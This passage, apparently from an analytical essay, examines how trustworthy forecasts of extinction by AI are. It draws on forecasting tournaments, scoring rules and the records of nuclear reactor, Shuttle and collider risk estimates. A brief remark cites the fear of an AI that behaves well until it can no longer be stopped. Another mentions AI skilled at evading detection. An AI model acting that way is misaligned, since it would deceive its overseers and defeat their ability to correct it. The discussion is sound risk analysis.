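The recalculation also does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection, that skill at forecasting some events may not carry over to others. A record of correct election forecasts gives us no reason to believe someone who predicts that aliens will land within a year. A forecaster could likewise be excellent on a thousand rare events, such as bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and hopeless on extinction by AI. The events used in the test must also be independent, and nobody knows their true probabilities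 in advance, so the organiser would have to guess which questions to include.

One way around the last problem is to forecast a game. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can replay the same position as many times as they like and count how often each outcome occurs. The institute is using the game to study forecasts of cause and effect, but researchers could also use the replays to test whether a forecaster can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent chance, though only inside a game.

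Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalizes a missed disaster so heavily, a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should report a figure toward the higher end of her range. More exactly, as they write in a footnote, she should report the mean. They suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively think of as a true belief. But the mean is the right figure for a bet, as with the hundred urns, so the rule doesn't inflate her estimate.

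Scoring can also reward people for underestimating a risk. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 0.01 per cent every year has a 90 per cent chance of outscoring an accurate one over the first ten years, because that is the chance that the disaster won't have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor call skill evaluation extremely sensitive to underestimation, but that is true only after the disaster, and after extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

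### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The institute's 2025 accuracy study, which it summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

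| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favours the experts by a factor of two to four, and multiplying the factors gives about 65 to 1 in their favour. But all four outcomes came largely from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

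The experts were not more accurate overall. Both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that technology moves fast.

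Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects had nearly identical accuracy. This undercuts the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay that anyone who uses these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. It also offers little support for the heavy weight Robins gave the superforecasters.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

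The study's most important result for p(doom) is that participants' short-range accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-range risks. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, and the best forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst. So the results give no reason to move towards either the sceptics or the pessimists. They don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-range risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and the groups differed little in accuracy.

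More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed a much more worried group. It asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and X followers, to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw a more than 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the group's median forecasts with what happened.

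| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% with a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, or 71.7% with a new model | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
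| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests but badly on events outside them. Part of their error on revenue came from a starting figure that was already months out of date. Even with a correct starting figure, the growth rates many of them used would have given at most about $19 billion.

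Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for hacking, 65 per cent for acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts therefore had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 per cent each time, but three questions are far too few to judge any forecaster.

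People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on near-term questions as people who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that a forecaster can expect AI to score high on tests soon and still think transformative AI is decades away, because the tests may be a poor guide to useful work. People with rival views of the future were also about equally accurate on near-term questions in the 2022 tournament.

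Good forecasters seem to be wrong about AI more often than about other subjects. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving by the end of the year one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes.

He gives two possible explanations. One is that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a run of wrong forecasts may amount to one large mistake that won't necessarily continue. The other is that the usual method, which starts from a historical base rate and adjusts it slightly, may work worse in this field than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The second explanation would give reason to distrust the superforecasters'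 dates for advanced AI, but it would not show that they were wrong about extinction, because their median estimate of that risk stayed low even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

Almost all the forecasts that people can check so far concern the early steps of the argument. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that even AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. No forecast about whether people could correct a dangerous superintelligence has been resolved.

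### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks that forecasting tournaments test the wrong skill. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he distinguishes predicting whether something will happen from dealing with the gain or harm if it does, which can be of any size. Suppose a trader correctly gives a crash a 1 per cent chance each year, and he earns £1 in every year without a crash and loses £200 in a year with one. He loses about £1 a year on average, even though his forecasts are correct.

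The difference matters most when losses have fat tails, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. On a common curve of this kind, the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. If a loss passes some threshold K, its average size is then

K × α / (α − 1)

Suppose everyone knows there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills more than 1,000 people. If the tail exponent α is 2, such an accident kills 2,000 people on average. If α is 1.1, it kills 11,000 (ignoring the limit set by the world's population). Forecasters could give the right probability of such an accident for centuries without learning which value of α is right.

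Tetlock once agreed with much of this. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) wrote that open-ended losses are sensitive to rare shocks and faulty models, while yes-or-no bets are largely immune. The disagreement sharpened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Taleb (2020) argued that forecasting a single number in a fat-tailed field violates "both common sense and probability theory", and that risk managers should study extremes instead of averages. He and his co-authors later called superforecasting a masquerade.

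Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that they had designed their programme to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, not to measure extreme risks. On more than 400 such questions over four years, its average Brier scores (lower is more accurate) were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of competing groups, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. They also asked how Taleb could decide what to pay to avoid a disaster without at least a tacit judgement of its probability. But they accepted that nobody knew how much their methods improve judgements of rare, extreme events.

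Taleb is right that a good Brier score doesn't prove skill at forecasting extreme losses, and Tetlock largely concedes this in his reply. Taleb's objection is weaker against forecasts of extinction, where the number of deaths hardly varies, than against forecasts of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, which could be anything from a factory explosion to the end of civilisation.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

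The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. If everyone else is trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts should be to look for the right answer too. When researchers tried this on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction by AI. Extra effort would uncover little evidence, and participants in a future tournament could look up the published medians and adjust them slightly, which would bring their forecasts closer together without anyone learning more about the risk.

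Even a sincere participant can have an incentive to report a number she doesn't believe. If she has found a good argument for a 10 per cent risk but expects the others to miss it and say 1 per cent, she scores best by saying 1 per cent. The tournament's prizes for persuasive explanations gave her a reason to share the argument, but hardly any participants changed their minds.

The participants in 2022 who best predicted the others' forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities of an AI disaster, which some readers have taken as a reason to trust low estimates. But more than half the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low figures, so the best predictors may have done well just because their own opinions were typical.

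### Learning about large disasters from small ones

Tetlock has joined the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project on smaller AI disasters that uses AI systems as forecasters. Harford reported some of their forecasts in September 2026. The largest disaster they consider is AI killing a tenth of humanity, and they put the chance of that at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 per cent.

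Forecasters can revise their estimates for larger disasters according to whether smaller ones happen. Suppose a forecaster gives the largest disaster a 5 per cent chance by 2050. She thinks an earlier AI accident that kills a thousand people has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the large disaster is coming, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't (both figures are invented). If the accident happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her estimate rises to about 14 per cent. If the deadline for the accident passes without one, the ratio is 0.5 and her estimate falls to about 2.6 per cent. This is a much bigger change than the sceptics of 2023 expected from most of the questions they considered.

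Not everyone would accept those likelihood ratios. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, so a few years without a serious accident would do little to reassure them. Someone who expects a deadly accident to lead to better safeguards might lower their estimate after such an accident. The method works best for people who think AI would cause smaller serious failures before a large one.

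Extending a curve from small disasters to large ones would have the same problem as titotal's terrorism example. The death of a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as large as the death of a thousand people. Of the disasters that kill at least a thousand people, about one in 900 would kill a tenth of humanity if α is 0.5, and about one in 60 would if α is 0.3. A handful of accidents would be too few to distinguish those values, and the worst disasters may have different causes from the smaller ones.

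AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which makes a test with 1,100 rare events look feasible, although somebody still has to write the questions and wait for the results. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Their skill at forecasting decades ahead is untested, and Alexander knows of only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, which covered human forecasters.

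AI forecasters also have weaknesses that matter for this project. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Linking a small disaster to a large one requires that kind of judgement. Researchers at the institute also told Alexander that an AI forecaster asked to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the view implies.

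## How earlier probability estimates of technological disaster turned out

Since the 1940s, engineers and physicists have estimated the chances of disasters that had never happened, from reactor meltdowns to the end of the world. Some of these estimates can now be compared with decades of results. Engineers usually use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from how often parts fail and people make mistakes.

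### Two pumps and a shared cable

An event tree starts with a mishap and follows what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one such system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers often know how reliable individual pumps and valves are, so they can use these trees to estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen.

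Suppose a reactor's main cooling pipe bursts one year in a hundred. There are two emergency pumps, either of which could keep the core cool, and each fails to start one time in a thousand (all these figures are invented). On the fault tree, emergency cooling fails only if both pumps do:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

On the event tree, the chance of a burst pipe followed by a loss of emergency cooling is one in 100 million a year.

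But suppose both pumps get their power through the same cable, which the analyst overlooked, and the cable fails one time in 10,000. The chance of losing both pumps is now

1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = about 1 in 9,900

The real risk is about a hundred times the calculated one, which leaves out the cable the pumps share. The cable is ten times as reliable as either pump but causes 99 per cent of the failures. Adding a third pump on the same cable would cut the calculated risk a thousandfold but the real risk by only 1 per cent.

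Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and overlooking it is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of premises about AI as if they were independent. One occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, but the operators kept the core covered with water by using pumps meant for other purposes.

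### The Reactor Safety Study

The first official estimate of the probability of a severe reactor accident was little more than a poll of experts. A 1957 study found that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely this was and settled on about one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

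The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, as NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a three-year project that involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for 100 reactors.

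The study estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. This counted deaths soon after the accident but not later cancers. The executive summary gave the probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction. It also claimed that the team was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

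By then, American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. That record could rule out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year (3 divided by 200). The study's figure was 300 times lower, and the evidence for the difference had to come from the fault trees.

Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that its stated margin of error was too small. They thought the study had dealt badly with common-cause failures, and they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added little to the risk. But the study had also often used regulators' cautious assumptions,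 and it gave operators no credit for improvising as they had at Browns Ferry.

Lewis and colleagues also wrote that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They still considered the method sound where enough data existed, though one member doubted it could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below what experience had established. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the presenter that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

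Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disagreed about the direction of the error, arguing that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by more than a factor of four. But it agreed that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were off by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the NRC no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. NRC staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

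### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity got out. By then, American reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of its range implied 11 per cent.

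The accident nevertheless improved the reputation of the study, which had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to both. The fault trees had been more useful for finding weak points than for calculating how often a core would melt. The NRC says that probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in its regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

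Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, operators switched off safety systems to carry out a test. The reactor was a Soviet type that the American study did not cover. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, a tsunami then flooded the backup generators, and three cores melted. The tsunami was a common cause of failure, like the cable in the example.

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The table leaves out partial melts in a few early or experimental reactors.

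| Basis | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, central figure | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, top of its range | 1 in 4,000 |
| One accident in American reactors | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Three accidents worldwide | about 1 in 6,700 |
| Five melted cores worldwide | about 1 in 4,000 |

The central figure was probably too low by a factor of about three to five, though chance could explain part of the gap. If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would be an 8 per cent chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of five or more independent core melts would be only 0.4 per cent, but the three at Fukushima were not independent. The worldwide count also combines reactors with very different designs and safety standards.

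More elaborate statistics have not settled the matter. In 2016, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette analysed the costs of about 200 nuclear incidents. They gave even odds of another event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, a wide range for a technology with such a long record. After half a century, there is enough experience to check the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts, but not its figure for accidents that cause 1,000 quick deaths, because no reactor accident has killed nearly that many people so soon.

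### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher probabilities coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

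The Shuttle flew 135 times. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, a loss rate of about one flight in 68. The chance of losing at least two shuttles over the whole programme was 39 per cent by the engineers' estimate of the risk per flight, and about one in a million by the managers' estimate.

Exactly two losses in 135 flights would be about 260,000 times as likely if the engineers' estimate were right as if the managers' were. Someone who started out 99.9 per cent sure that the managers were right, and who considered only these two estimates, should have been more than 99 per cent sure after those flights that the engineers were right. Forecasters of extinction can't get a comparable record to test their estimates against.

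The evidence was much weaker before the first loss. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* had a 79 per cent chance on the engineers' figure and nearly 100 per cent on the managers', a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in the managers' favour. Inspectors had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. NASA took the safe landings as a sign that the seals had some margin, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. A seal failed on the cold morning of the *Challenger* launch, after Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against flying.

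*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares these warnings with those about AI and argues that the difference is one of degree, because the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. They did lack such trials, but they had damaged seals from the same rockets to examine, and Feynman could look up how often other rockets had failed, while nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

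### The source of "three in a million"

In 1942, while physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that burning air would always lose energy through radiation faster than the reactions could replace it. They also recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

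The three-in-a-million risk that popular accounts often attribute to the scientists, that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to her article, published 17 years after the events he recalled, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would have accepted, and the calculations came out slightly below it. The 1946 report gives no such probability, and Bethe later insisted that ignition had never been possible.

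More than 500 nuclear explosions above ground have not set the air on fire. But Los Alamos made a serious mistake in another calculation. In 1954 its scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had overlooked what one form of lithium in the bomb would do. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

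### Colliders and the chance that an argument is wrong

Castle Bravo is one of the examples that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use to explain model error, the possibility that the argument behind an estimate is itself wrong. A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The full probability is

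P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that the chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand. The two parts come to

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in a thousand × 1 in a thousand) = just over 1 in a million

This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second part.

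A one in a thousand chance of a serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Errors can also be more fundamental than faulty arithmetic or a missing reaction. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat.

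Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a speck of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar and often more violent collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. One safety analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

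The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk. The reasoning was also flawed because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. This is poor evidence, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

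Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They avoided the problem by looking at when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion a year, so fixing the flaw lowered the estimated risk.

The weakest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. In the worked example, if the chance of disaster when the argument fails is one in a million, the total chance of disaster is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have little idea what this number should be for colliders. In practice it is the probability somebody would give if they had never read the report, so using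 the formula still requires choosing a prior.

Still, even a rough guess at how reliable such arguments are shows that the most extreme figures mean little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would destroy the Earth, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

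Mangano and Steven Giddings set out the written safety case in 2008, using several successive arguments and giving no probability. Microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they lost their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

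If each of the three arguments had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. As with the emergency pumps, this calculation holds only if the arguments share no weakness. Ord and colleagues thought the three together were much stronger than any one alone, but they wanted a further review before the collider started. The collider has since run for years without harm, which does little to show whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

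Allowing for model error moves very low and very high estimates towards the middle. Suppose somebody accepts LeCun's estimate of 0.01 per cent for extinction by AI but sees a 10 per cent chance that his reasoning is wrong, and would put the risk at 5 per cent if it were. Their overall estimate is about 0.5 per cent, or 50 times LeCun's figure. If they instead accept Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent with the same 10 per cent doubt, and would put the risk at 50 per cent if his reasoning were wrong, their overall estimate is 95 per cent, which raises the chance of survival from one in 10,000 to one in 20.

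### Whether predictions of doom always fail

People who dismiss all predictions of doom on the grounds that they have always been wrong usually cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anybody did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. New varieties of wheat and rice, along with fertiliser and irrigation, let harvests grow faster than the population. Ehrlich underestimated how well people would respond, much as the reactor study did not account for operators improvising.

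How much a run of failed predictions proves depends on how confident the forecasters were. Suppose twenty people each predict a different, unrelated disaster, and none happens.

| Probability each forecaster gave | Chance of twenty failures if they were all right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |

Such a record would discredit forecasters as certain as Ehrlich, but it would be only mild evidence against those who gave a probability of 10 per cent.

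A forecaster could also treat the failed prophecies as a reference class for a new one. If the forecaster adds the usual imaginary half-success and half-failure to the count, twenty failures give a prior of 2.4 per cent and a hundred give 0.5 per cent. Both priors are lower than Hinton's 10 per cent and much higher than LeCun's figure. They depend on the new prophecy being comparable to the failed ones, a comparison Robins came to reject.

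A long run of false alarms gives people more reason to ignore the next alarm than to feel safe. If people predict catastrophe from every new technology, another prediction is hardly evidence, because it would be about as likely whether or not the technology was dangerous (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The listener should then judge the technology by other evidence. The record also looks worse if one counts only predictions of the end of the world and leaves out correct warnings of smaller disasters, like those of the *Challenger* engineers.

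The record of failed extinction predictions has the same flaw as the collider argument. Nobody could have lived to record a correct prediction, so survivors would see only failed ones whether their world was dangerous or safe. Suppose a thousand civilisations each face ten threats, and each threat has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. About 350 civilisations survive all ten. Their historians can truthfully write that every prediction of extinction has failed, although the threats were real and destroyed the other 650. Some philosophers would still treat our survival as a sign that the risks were low, because safe worlds have more people in them to ask the question.

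### What carries over to AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI. It focuses on people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control.

They think the reactor study's basic approach is useful for AI. Analysts can break a disaster into steps and write down the assumptions and evidence behind each one. Even before anyone estimates a probability, this can reveal gaps in the evidence and steps where one safeguard would block many routes to disaster.

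The list of possible failures is harder to carry over from reactors to AI. Reactor engineers know what their machine is made of and roughly how it will be used, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody thought to list. Several participants therefore regarded the results of many current risk models as lower bounds. A regulator can use a lower bound to help decide which danger to tackle first, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

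Common causes are also likely to be a bigger problem with AI. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the steps of an attack tend to succeed together. Most current risk models still treat the steps as independent. Accounting for the connections soon becomes difficult, because five uncertain quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45, and there is little data on any of these pairs. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

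Modellers also can't check the totals the way insurers check flood models against records of floods, because the AI catastrophes in question haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by running trials of how much AI helps inexperienced hackers and comparing the results with the model's assumptions. Where even that is impossible, modellers depend on expert judgement. Some participants were interested in using language models to simulate the experts, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems being assessed would help produce the assessment.

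The participants broadly agreed that the field should use several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage from cyberattacks but show that the same one of three safeguards would reduce it most, and that may be enough for a decision. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979 when it allowed its staff to use the reactor study for comparing designs. Matching results are weaker evidence, though, if all the models rely on estimates from the same few experts.

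Participants in the workshop said that an organisation that provides services to an AI developer should not also audit it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it sponsored a study of the risks of an industry it promoted. The participants also pointed to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which was set up because companies were reluctant to share safety data directly with regulators. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses that developers now have reasons to keep quiet, and give modellers some failure data of the kind reactor engineers had for pumps and valves.

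## How the public hears and judges these forecasts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed engineers who could check a fault tree, but most people see an AI forecast as a single number in the news, often without being told exactly what event it covers or by when.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. The table shows three polls that asked questions close to this one. The Yahoo News figures come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and the Politico figures from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* ("Fear of artificial intelligence is growing"). The third poll is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and its dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential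 Threat to Humanity*.

| Poll | Dates | US adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | 17% thought it almost certain; 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |

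The pollsters asked different questions, so the totals of 53, 63 and 73 per cent do not by themselves show that alarm is rising. Somebody who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell YouGov that extinction is unlikely. People may be "concerned" because they think an outcome is likely, or because they think it is so bad that even a small chance matters.

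"Moderate risk" is just as vague. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Politico's respondents could have differed at least as much. Interia summarised the poll by saying that 63 per cent of Americans see a serious threat to humanity, although that figure includes the 26 per cent who chose "moderate". An editor could also have reported that only 37 per cent see more than a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's more careful wording, that 63 per cent say AI could destroy humanity "one day".

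The worry extends beyond the United States. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally"), Politico also polled Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and in every country more than half of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

It is hard to say whether the warnings of September 2026 changed anyone's mind. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That figure rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, and then stayed between 50 and 52. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 55 per cent of 1,397 adults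 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in late September, after the warnings, the figure was 53 per cent, which is no real change given the margins of error. General pessimism about AI had therefore grown before the warnings but not after them. No pollster seems to have asked about extinction in the same words just before and just after.

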